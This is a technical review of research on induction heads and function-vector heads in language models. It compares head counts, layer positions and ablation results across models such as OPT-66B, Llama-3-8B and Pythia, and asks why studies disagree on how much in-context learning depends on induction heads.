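The literal copying head is in layer 21. In the Harry Potter passage, it promotes the next token when names such as "Dursley" and phrases such as "a small son" reappear. When Olsson and colleagues repeated the first few sentences at the end of the passage, the head helped reproduce them in full.

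The translation head is in layer 7. Olsson and colleagues gave the model the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, followed by its French and German translations. As the model works through a translation, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that should be translated next. Its attention moves back and forth rather than forward one token at a time, because the languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word.

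The translation head copies more strongly than its copying score of 0.20 suggests. Under the formula reconstructed earlier, a score of 0.20 means that the attended token gets about 43% of the total logit increase across 25 tokens, compared with 4% if the head raised them all equally. For the literal copying head, the figure is about 90%. On the translated sentences, the translation head doesn't always directly raise the logit of the right word, even when it attends to the right place. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further, but they didn't test what those layers do with it. Their guess would make sense for a head so early in the model, since the English word "temple" would still have to be converted into the German word "Tempel".

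To test the pattern-matching head, Anthropic's researchers made up a task with four categories. Each line has a month or colour, then an animal or fruit, then a number for that combination of types. "April frog" gets 0, "June grape" gets 1, "purple frog" gets 2 and "blue pear" gets 3. To predict the number for a new line, it helps to find an earlier line of the same category. The head puts about 65% of its attention on the correct positions, compared with roughly 25% if it spread its attention evenly across equally common categories. It often skips lines that share a word with the current one but belong to a different category, which it could not do by matching exact tokens.

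These examples show that a head can pass the random-token test and also match by category or meaning. They don't show how common such heads are, because Olsson and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The 65% measures attention, not how often the model gives the right answer, and without ablations we can't tell how much the model depends on these heads for either task.

We also don't know why the same heads both copy exactly and match more loosely. Olsson and colleagues suggest that copying may be a special case of a more general operation, just as translating English into English would reproduce the original. Alternatively, a head may copy exactly when it uses simple token information, and match more loosely when earlier layers have written a more abstract representation. If those layers represent "temple" and "Tempel" similarly, the same QK circuit could match them without a change in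 its weights.

### How strong the evidence is

Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence for two claims. The first is that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which they define as the token-loss difference, and the second is that induction heads contribute most of it. For small attention-only models, they call the evidence strong and causal for both claims. For small models with MLPs, they call it strong and causal for the first claim but medium for the second. For large models, they call it medium and mostly correlational for both, although they also count the known mechanism as support for the first.

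"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the smeared-key experiment as weak evidence for large models, the example heads as a sign of plausibility, and the similarity between small and large models as an analogy. Only the co-occurrence during training gets a medium rating for the claim that induction heads contribute most of the token-loss difference, so the case for large models depends heavily on timing. Even the medium rating seems somewhat generous, given how few checkpoints the large models have in the relevant window.

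Olsson and colleagues connect their causal results to large models with an argument from similarity. Models of every size with at least two layers form induction heads, go through the phase change and reach about the same token-loss difference. If the mechanism changed somewhere between the small and large models, they argue, the measurements should show it. But these measurements may be bad at detecting such a change, since a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one could reach about the same score in different ways.

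In the alternative explanation that Olsson and colleagues find most compelling, other heads that build on earlier heads also form during the phase change. A two-layer model has only 24 heads and may have little room for anything beyond induction. The 40-layer model has 1,600, so it could have many other combinations of heads, and above some size these could contribute more than the induction heads do. The curves would look much the same either way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to remove induction heads from large models or prevent them from forming. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, training models with much less incentive to copy. They found that the models could still learn tasks from examples when the answer did not appear in the prompt.

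## OPT-66B and other open models: how many induction heads, and in which layers

Anthropic's researchers didn't ablate heads in their full-scale models because of the compute it would have taken. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in a much larger model, OPT-66B, by estimating each head's importance instead of measuring it. Meta released OPT-66B as an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. It has 66 billion parameters and 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 heads in total. Bansal and colleagues also ran the repeated-random-token test on every head, so we can compare the heads that match prefixes with those that matter for few-shot accuracy.

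### Pruning OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues ablated the MLPs one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell, since there are only 64 of them. For the heads, they used an estimate based on gradients:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|A_h^T\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output on one example, $L$ is the model's loss on the correct answer, and the average is over the examples in a task. The gradient $\partial L/\partial A_h$ measures how quickly the loss changes with each entry of the output. The product of the gradient and the output estimates how much the loss would change if the output were set to zero. For example, if the output is (2, −1) and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1), the product is −0.7, so zeroing the head should raise the loss by about 0.7.

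One forward and backward pass over the examples scores all 4,608 heads, but the estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as a head's output shrinks to zero. Because the score uses an absolute value, a head that hurts performance can look as important as one that helps. The score can also understate the importance of heads that do the same job, as can removing heads one at a time.

Bansal and colleagues then tested the ranking by removing heads. They used 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. For each task, they zero-ablated the least important tenth of the heads (about 460), measured accuracy, ablated the next tenth, and so on.

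Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were removed. For the MLPs, that threshold was about 20% with no examples in the prompt and 10% with examples. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLPs together lowered average zero-shot accuracy by 5 percentage points. With five examples, removing 60% of the heads and 20% of the MLPs lowered average accuracy by 4 points.

One MLP in OPT-66B has as many parameters as 144 heads, so removing whole MLPs is a much coarser operation than removing heads. This experiment wouldn't detect it if half of every MLP were dispensable, so these numbers don't show that heads are more redundant than MLPs.

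The tasks also differed in some ways that the flat average doesn't show. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, the intact model already did poorly, so it had little accuracy to lose. On two other tasks, zero-shot accuracy was higher with 70% of the heads removed than with all of them in place. However, Bansal and colleagues never re-estimated the heads' importance after removing some of them, and they note that simple methods like theirs tend to understate how much can be pruned.

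Different tasks depend on many of the same heads. Among the top 30% of heads for one reading-comprehension task, 71% were also in the top 30% for a causal-reasoning task, compared with the 30% expected by chance. However, a task's head rankings change with the number of examples in the prompt. The correlation between rankings with zero and five examples was only 0.37 on average.

### Which heads match prefixes in OPT-66B

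For the prefix-matching test, Bansal and colleagues used 100 random sequences of 25 to 223 tokens, each repeated four times. Varying the length rules out heads that just attend a fixed distance back. Their pseudocode sums the attention to all the correct targets before averaging over tokens, so a perfect head scores 1. Crosbie and Shutova say they followed this approach, so they probably summed the attention too.

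Bansal and colleagues found high prefix-matching scores in "a small subset" of heads, all in layer 31 or above. More heads had high copying scores, mostly in layer 41 or above. They describe heads that score high on both measures as plausible induction heads, but give neither a count nor a cut-off score. They show the scores only as colours on a map of the model.

The copying heads may appear to be in later layers partly because the copying score does not account for what subsequent layers do with a head's output. Some heads in layers 31 to 40 could therefore contribute to copying despite a low score.

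### Do the important heads match prefixes?

Bansal and colleagues compared induction with importance by removing the least important heads first and tracking how much of the total prefix-matching score remained. Most of the total remained after they removed 20% of the heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%. If the two measures were unrelated, the total would have fallen roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed, so the least important heads tend to have low prefix-matching scores. Heads that matter when the prompt contains examples also had higher scores than heads that matter when it doesn't, which makes sense if examples give a head something to match.

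Bansal and colleagues conclude that induction heads overlap with the heads that matter for these tasks and can do more than copy. The overlap is real, but a total score over 4,608 heads is a poor measure of the strongest few. For example, if 60 heads scored 0.8 and the rest scored 0.01, the total would be about 93. Nearly half of that would come from heads that don't match prefixes at all, since a head would score about 0.01 just by spreading its attention evenly.

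Accuracy held up until about 70% of the heads were removed, but the prefix-matching total fell steeply from 40% onward. The model could apparently lose a fair amount of prefix matching without doing much worse on the tasks. The totals don't show whether it lost strong induction heads or only many weak ones. Bansal and colleagues removed heads by importance, not by prefix-matching score, so they didn't measure what the induction heads contribute.

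The total copying score, by contrast, fell steadily from the first removals. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes this as a sign that nearly all heads can copy, and uses it to justify selecting induction heads by prefix matching alone. However, it says the heads were removed in order of their copying scores, when Bansal and colleagues removed them in order of importance. Their version of the copying score also runs from 0 to 1 rather than −1 to 1, so a head that promoted tokens at random would still score slightly above zero. Summed over thousands of heads, these small scores could make copying look more widespread than it is.

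### Counts in smaller models

Other researchers have looked for induction heads in smaller open models, and some give counts. Tom Lieberum's replication, published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, gives head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B (32 layers) as examples. He gave the models the opening of the first Harry Potter book with its first paragraph repeated. In both heads, nearly every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it the first time.

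In Llama-3-8B, about 31 heads (3%) scored at least 0.3 on Crosbie and Shutova's test, and these were spread over many layers. Crosbie and Shutova also scored all 2,304 heads of InternLM2-20B, a 48-layer model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and again found high-scoring heads in various layers, but they don't say how many.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) used nearly the same cut-off, with 64 random tokens shown twice. It reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, and 4 in models with an extra output built for copying. The ordinary models were much worse at predicting the repeated tokens in longer sequences. With 1,024 tokens shown twice, the one with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly. A count from short sequences therefore may not reflect how many heads can copy over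 long distances.

Yin and Steinhardt covered the most models: seven from Pythia (a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI), four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. Most of the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score were in the early-middle layers. Lieberum found that candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly begin around the middle, but his two examples are 44% and 38% of the way through their models, so both descriptions could reasonably apply to the same layers.

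### Grouped-query attention and other newer designs

In the original transformer, every head has its own query, key and value weights. Many recent models save memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights. Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention pattern, so the prefix-matching test works as before. Llama-3-8B uses grouped-query attention and has roughly 31 high-scoring heads, so sharing keys and values doesn't prevent induction heads from forming.

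Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers of 8 heads each, also uses grouped-query attention. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), its strongest induction head is in layer 15 and scores 0.94. Others are in layers 4, 17 and 22. On ordinary text, the layer 15 head's output varied less in direction than that of nearly every other head, ranking 203rd of 208, so the head seems to do little until something in the text repeats.

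*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three Pythia models with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. In the larger Pythia models, high scores are scattered across layers. In Qwen2.5 they are fewer and more concentrated, clustering around layers 14 to 20 of 28 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The title implies that architecture explains such differences, but the two families also differ in training data and number of heads (784 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B). Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training otherwise identical models with and without it.

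Two papers disagree about which layer contains Pythia-160M's strongest induction head. *Architecture, Not Scale* puts it in layer 8, but Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, puts it in layer 4. EleutherAI released two versions of each Pythia model, one trained on data with duplicate documents removed, so the two papers may have tested different versions. If they tested the same version, one of the tests probably has an error.

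In multi-head latent attention, a more unusual design, all heads in a layer compute their keys and values from the same compressed vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports five induction heads among the 192 heads in one such model, all in layer 12. One hypothesis is that the shared vector encourages induction heads to form in the same layer. However, the test used short passages from simple stories rather than random tokens, so some of the five heads may have been following familiar phrases.

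The table puts the main results side by side. Where a source gives no number, the cell says so.

| Model | Total heads | Induction heads | Cut-off | Layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 4,608 | "a small subset" | none given | 31 and above, of 64 | Bansal and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | one example | attends and copies | 21 of 48 | Lieberum |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 640 | one example | attends and copies | 12 of 32 | Lieberum |
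| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | about 31 | score of 0.3 or more | spread over many | Crosbie and Shutova |
| Ordinary 1.7B models | not given | 13 to 15 | score above 0.3 | not given | Godey and Artzi |
| Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 | 48 to 1,200 | about 1 to 24, by definition | top 2% | mostly early-middle | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | not given | none given | about 14 to 20, of 28 | *Architecture, Not Scale* |
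| Latent-attention model | 192 | 5 | none given | 12 | *Through the Bottleneck* |

Only the counts for Llama-3-8B and the 1.7B models use nearly the same cut-off, and even those come from sequences that differed in length and number of copies. The cut-off can easily affect the count more than the size of the model does. For example, Li and colleagues used their elbow rule to count 24 to 26 heads in fine-tuned GPT-2 small, more than Godey and Artzi found in models over ten times as large.

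The layers are a little more consistent. Most of the strong heads are near the middle, although Gemma-2-2B has one as early as layer 4. OPT-66B looks like an exception to the early-middle pattern, and it also differs from Anthropic's 40-layer model, where most induction heads are in the first half. But layer 31 of 64 is almost exactly halfway, so the difference may be smaller than the paper's phrase "upper layers" suggests.

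### What changes with size

The strongest induction head is about as strong in small models as in large ones. Saldaña Ulloa tested eight models with up to about 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98. The top score in Llama-3-8B is also 0.98. The score can't exceed 1, so larger models have little room to do better on this test.

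Yin and Steinhardt found that across their twelve models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the maximum score rises slightly with size, while the average of the top 2% falls slightly. The maximum could rise because larger models have more heads, and therefore more chances for one to score very high.

The average can fall even if larger models have more strong induction heads and those heads score just as high. Suppose a model with 100 heads has two that score 0.9, so its top 2% average 0.9. A model with 1,000 heads has ten that score 0.9 and ten that score 0.5, so its top 2% average 0.7. The larger model has five times as many strong heads, but they make up a smaller share of the total. *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that the number of high-scoring heads in Pythia grows with model size, which would fit this explanation.

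It is unclear whether these trends continue in much larger models. OPT-66B appears to be the largest model with published prefix-matching scores for each head, which date from 2022. The next largest seems to be InternLM2-20B, from 2024. Comparable work from 2025 and 2026 mostly stops at around 8 billion parameters, the size of the Llama-3.1-8B model that Bajaj and colleagues tested. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), for example, covers OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That model's leading token-copying heads include ones in layers 9, 18 and 21.

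There also seem to be no published induction scores for mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with several alternatives and send each token to only a few of them. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It maps retrieval-transition heads in a 42-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but it selects these heads with a different test, so the maps don't show where the induction heads are. Mixture-of-experts models usually keep ordinary attention heads, so researchers could run the repeated-random-token test on them unchanged.

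## Removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B, InternLM2-20B and twelve other models

Bansal and colleagues didn't test how OPT-66B performs without its induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and accuracy on some tasks fell from over 90% to little better than guessing. Yin and Steinhardt removed them from twelve other models and concluded that few-shot accuracy depends mostly on function-vector heads, while induction heads contribute little in the larger models. Both pairs of researchers used mean ablation, compared the result with removing random heads, and measured few-shot accuracy, so their disagreement is hard to explain by differences in method.

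### Ablating the top 1% and 3% of heads

Crosbie and Shutova ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 or 69 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they ablated random heads instead, taking as many from each layer as there were ablated induction heads in that layer. Without this control, the damage might come from disturbing important layers rather than from losing induction heads.

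The experiments used three letter tasks and two word tasks, all with arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". The letter tasks use the alternating pattern described earlier, strings like V D D D, and five-letter palindromes. In the first word task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". When the question is "mango shark", the prompt never includes "mango monkey" as an example, so the model can't answer by matching a repeated word.

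The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would get 50%. "Blocked" refers to attention knockout.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 1% blocked | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
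| InternLM2-20B, alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

Removing about ten induction heads from Llama-3-8B eliminates more than three quarters of its advantage over guessing on the alternating-letters task. Removing ten random heads from the same layers eliminates about an eighth.

The word pairs look different. Removing the top 1% of heads costs Llama-3-8B only 3 points, but removing the top 3% costs 30. Perhaps several heads can do the same job, and accuracy holds up until too few are left. Or the heads ranked roughly 11th to 31st may do something that the word task needs and the letter task doesn't, such as matching words by category. The experiment can't separate these explanations. (The paper's text gives 18.3 points as the largest loss on the ten-example word tasks, but that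 number comes from the knockout experiment. In its table, ablation costs up to 32.2 points.)

InternLM2-20B loses less accuracy overall. On the alternating letters, removing three times as many heads makes little difference. On a harder word task with four labels and 20 examples, where chance accuracy is 25%, accuracy falls from 77.3% to 67.9% with the top 1% of heads removed and to 41.3% with the top 3% removed.

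On alternating letters, Llama-3-8B's accuracy is 59.5% after zero ablation of the top 1% of heads, almost the same as after mean ablation. The random heads in the zero-ablation runs could come from any layer except the last, and removing them lowered accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 5.4 points for the layer-matched random heads in the mean-ablation runs. Matching the layers therefore seems to make the control stricter, although the change of ablation method could account for some of the difference.

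### What attention knockout adds

Crosbie and Shutova adapted the knockout to each kind of task. In the word tasks, they stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of its own category. For example, a head at "cabinet" could not attend to the professions that had followed earlier pieces of furniture. In the letter tasks, they applied the rule only to labels, colons and line breaks.

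The final colon in the prompt matters most because the model has to produce a label there. A label follows every earlier colon, so the rule stops the induction heads from attending to any earlier label from that position. Blocking the top 1% of heads in this way lowers Llama-3-8B's score on the alternating letters by 26.0 points, to 65.3%, while removing the heads completely lowers it by 31.6 points. Most of these heads' contribution to the task therefore seems to depend on a small set of positions.

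Matching exact tokens is not enough to solve the task, though. Five of the ten examples are labelled "Foo" and five "Bar", and every label follows a colon, so a head that only matched earlier colons would support both answers equally. To help, the head has to give more weight to the labels of strings that resemble the new one, which Crosbie and Shutova call a "fuzzy" version of prefix matching.

Crosbie and Shutova looked for category matching in the attention patterns of the five highest-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B. At the final colon of one word-pair prompt, the top head (head 30 in layer 15) attends mostly to labels, especially "Foo", the right answer. At "ape", the last piece of "grape", it attends to tokens that came after other fruits. The researchers found that the preference for the correct label was inconsistent across heads and clearest in later layers. These are only a few hand-inspected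 examples, but they fit the idea that some induction heads match categories as well as tokens.

The knockout would impair any head that needs to read the labels, including one that reads them to form a summary of the task. The result therefore doesn't show how a head selects the right label or distinguish induction heads from function-vector heads.

In InternLM2-20B, blocking the top 3% of heads lowers accuracy on the alternating letters to 61.2%, while removing them lowers it to 72.5%. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on the induction pattern. The difference may also be a side effect of the method, because a blocked head still spreads its full attention over the remaining positions and may copy misleading information from them. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with something fairly neutral.

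### Language tasks with real and arbitrary labels

Crosbie and Shutova also tested models on seven language datasets, measuring the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. On SUBJ, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is subjective, ten examples raise Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 52.6% to 74.7%. After removing the top 1% of heads, ten examples raise it only from 52.7% to 60.7%, so the benefit is 64% smaller. Removing random heads instead makes the benefit 12% smaller.

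The largest percentage drop is on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Removing the heads cuts the benefit of examples by 113%, but that benefit was small to begin with. Llama-3-8B gets 92.4% without any examples, and ten examples add only 2.2 points. Removing the heads lowers ten-example accuracy by 2.1 points and raises zero-example accuracy by 0.4, so the model then does slightly worse with examples than without them.

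A difference between two accuracies, like the token-loss difference, can also make damage look like an improvement. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing random heads raises the measured benefit of the examples from 1.8 points to 5.2. This is because the model gets much worse without the examples, not because they become more useful.

A more informative comparison uses the same datasets but replaces meaningful labels, such as "positive" and "negative", with "Foo" and "Bar". Because the new labels don't describe the text, the model has to learn from the prompt which label goes with which kind of text. The table gives the change in Llama-3-8B's ten-example accuracy, in percentage points.

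| Dataset | Meaningful labels, top 1% removed | Meaningful labels, random 1% removed | Arbitrary labels, top 1% removed | Arbitrary labels, random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | −2.1 | 0.0 | −23.3 | −1.0 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | −0.4 | −2.5 | −18.9 | −8.0 |
| SUBJ (subjectivity) | −14.0 | −1.5 | −20.1 | −4.6 |

On SST-2, the same heads matter about ten times as much when the labels are arbitrary. This is good evidence that the model uses these heads to learn the labels rather than to understand the reviews. SUBJ fits this pattern. Its meaningful labels are "Yes" and "No", but the intact model scores close to chance without examples, so it still has to learn from the prompt how to use those labels.

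InternLM2-20B is an exception on SST-2. Even with arbitrary labels, it loses only 0.7 points when the top 1% of heads are removed and 1.8 points when the top 3% are. On RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another, it loses 18.4 points with arbitrary labels. Having to learn the labels from the prompt therefore doesn't always make a model depend on its strongest induction heads.

Crosbie and Shutova did not use knockout on the language datasets. They also point out that ablation can show that induction heads are important, but not that they are the only important heads.

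### Finding function-vector heads

If a prompt contains "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", an induction head can find earlier words and arrows, but it can't copy the answer "late" because that word is not in the prompt. The model could instead apply a representation of the task, something like "give the opposite", to "early". A vector that represents the task in this way is called a function vector, and the heads that supply it are called function-vector heads.

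Yin and Steinhardt identify these heads by their effect on the model's answers, using a method introduced by Todd and colleagues in 2024. For each task $t$ and each head $a$, they:

1. Run the model on many correct ten-example prompts for the task and average the head's output. Call the average $\bar{a}^t$.
2. Make bad prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short". The prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
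3. Run the model on a bad prompt $\tilde{p}$, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by $\bar{a}^t$.
4. Measure how much the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer $y$.

In symbols, the function-vector score for one prompt is

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. If the model gives "late" a probability of 0.05 on the bad prompt and 0.20 after the replacement, the head scores 0.15. Yin and Steinhardt average this over 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks.

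Because of the averaging in step 1, this tests more than whether a head is useful. The average comes from prompts with many different questions, so it contains little information about any one answer. If the average helps the model answer "late", that is probably because it carries information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt also tested whether the vectors can trigger a task. They summed the average outputs of the top 2% of function-vector heads and inserted the sum into the residual stream a third of the way through the model, again on prompts with shuffled answers. They used a sum from random heads as the control. Inserting the function-vector sum recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in most models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

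Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers than induction heads. The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by prefix-matching score overlap little or not at all. Where they overlap, they share only about one to three heads, because each set has at most 24 heads, even in the largest model. The scores are still related, since function-vector heads have fairly high prefix-matching scores and induction heads have similarly high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt compare percentiles instead of using a correlation across all heads, because most heads score low on both measures.

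### Ablation with exclusion

When Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads by score alone, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random ones, and the gap between the two special kinds narrowed as more heads went. That could happen just because the two lists increasingly contain the same heads. To separate them, they repeated the experiment with exclusion:

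1. Score every head on both measures.
2. Protect the top 2% of function-vector heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, this is about 20.
3. Rank the rest by prefix-matching score and ablate the highest-scoring ones, from 1% to 20% of the model's heads.
4. Do the same in reverse, protecting the top 2% of induction heads and ablating heads by function-vector score.

The accuracy tests used 19 tasks that had not been used to score the heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

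The pattern changed for the token-loss difference. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap shrank in larger models. Elsewhere in the paper, Yin and Steinhardt say that function-vector heads do not strongly influence the token-loss difference, which overstates the contrast in the largest models. They report all these effects as curves, not numbers.

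Excluding function-vector heads from the ablation may also spare some heads that perform induction, but probably few of the strongest ones. In the seven models with no overlap, the exclusion spares none of the top 2% of induction heads. Ablations of up to 2% should therefore remove the same heads with or without the exclusion, or nearly the same heads if using fewer tasks to compute the scores changed them. In the other five models, the exclusion spares only a few of the top 2%. The exclusion makes more difference in larger ablations, which would otherwise include function-vector heads with moderately high prefix-matching scores.

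A greater concern is that some protected heads may do a kind of induction that random tokens don't reveal. A head that finds earlier examples of the same category but never matches exact tokens would score poorly on prefix matching. If its output helps with many tasks, it could get a high function-vector score and be protected. Excluding it from removal would then preserve the fuzzy matching that Crosbie and Shutova consider part of induction.

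The reverse experiment has a similar weakness. Yin and Steinhardt describe the remaining function-vector heads as having low induction scores, but the procedure protects only the top 2% of induction heads from removal. It can still remove function-vector heads at the 90th to 95th percentile of prefix matching, and these may do some copying.

The comparison also favors the function-vector ranking. The function-vector score measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, while the prefix-matching score measures where a head attends in random text. We should therefore expect the function-vector ranking to be better at finding the heads that few-shot accuracy depends on, even though the test uses different tasks. The average outputs of function-vector heads can trigger tasks, which is better evidence that these heads do something other than copy.

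### Depth-grown and looped models

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the exclusion experiment in three models of around 3 billion parameters that they had trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second, a depth-grown model, started with four layers and gained more during training by duplicating existing ones, after which the duplicates could change independently. The third, a looped model, had 28 distinct layers but applied one block of eight twice in each forward pass, so the input went through 36 layers.

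In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's findings in models they did not study. But when Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one on both measures. How much a model depends on induction heads therefore varies with how its developers build up its depth, even when size and training data are similar.

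Duplication probably helps explain this in the grown model. Ten of the twelve heads in its top 2% descend from two heads that already had high prefix-matching scores in the original four layers. The grown model also ends training with higher scores than the ordinary one. Higher scores can't be the whole explanation for the looped model, because its top scores are close to the ordinary model's, yet it depends more on its top-scoring heads.

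Kapl and colleagues also measured how ablation affects loss at each position in a text, which helps explain why the two measures disagree. With 9% of heads removed, ablating function-vector heads hurts prediction early in the text, and the damage then mostly levels off. Ablating induction heads does little at first but hurts more as the text goes on, which makes sense if later tokens have more earlier text to match.

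The token-loss difference subtracts out any increase in loss that is the same at both positions. For example, if removing function-vector heads raised the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the token-loss difference would not change. Function-vector heads can therefore matter a lot for ordinary text and still have little effect on this measure. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing them raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text. In the grown and looped models, the induction heads eventually became more important.

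### Can the two sets of results both be right?

Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from earlier work mainly because of the choice of measure. That is a good explanation for the contrast with Olsson and colleagues, who used the token-loss difference, but not with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy.

Heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads could explain part of it. Crosbie and Shutova did not protect function-vector heads, so the roughly ten heads they removed from Llama-3-8B, the top 1%, could have included some of these. If the overlap is like that in the twelve other models, they removed one or two at most. One or two heads can matter a lot, but it would be surprising if they accounted for nearly all of a 32-point loss. Function-vector heads could account for a larger part of the damage from removing the top 3%. Llama-2-7B, the closest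 relative of Llama-3-8B among the twelve models, is not a very reliable guide because its function-vector scores are unusually low.

The methods also differ slightly. Crosbie and Shutova took their averages from ordinary text, while Yin and Steinhardt took theirs from few-shot prompts. Averaging over few-shot prompts could preserve whatever a head contributes to every such prompt. This probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, since both pairs of researchers found similar results with zero ablation.

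The difference in tasks seems more important. In the letter tasks, the model can only learn from the prompt that "Foo" is a possible answer. Yin and Steinhardt class 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, including translation, antonyms and the capitals of countries. For most of these, the model has to recall the answer from its training and needs the examples only to tell which task it is doing. A summary of the task would help a lot with this, but copying a token from an earlier example usually wouldn't.

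The SST-2 results from Crosbie and Shutova support this explanation because, with the same model, reviews and ablated heads, changing the labels raises the loss in accuracy from 2.1 to 23.3 points. The explanation also fits the finding by Şahin and colleagues that models whose training encourages copying less can still learn tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

Letter-pattern tasks probably need copying more than most language tasks do, but they also require comparing the new string with the old ones. We don't know which heads make that comparison. A direct test would be to find the function-vector heads in Llama-3-8B, protect them, and then remove the induction heads on the letter tasks. Neither paper includes this test. If accuracy still fell to near 50%, the original result would be hard to attribute to shared heads.

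Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in Pythia start out as induction heads during training, which complicates the distinction between the two kinds. Later components can also partly compensate for an ablation, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the ablated heads did little in the intact model.

### Recalling a list in order

If copying makes the difference, induction heads should matter most when the model has to reproduce part of the prompt. Bajaj and colleagues tested this with lists of 14 different letters in random order. Their prompt alternates lists with exact copies of them, and the model has to copy the tenth list. They measured how often the model follows a letter it has produced with the letter that came next in the list.

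Each list uses 14 of the same 25 letters, and each of the first nine lists appears twice. A given letter therefore appears about ten times before the list that the model has to copy, usually followed by a different letter. Matching the current letter is not enough, so the model also has to favour the most recent list or match several letters at once.

Bajaj and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B did not reliably learn the task. The table shows the probability of continuing with the correct next letter.

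| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

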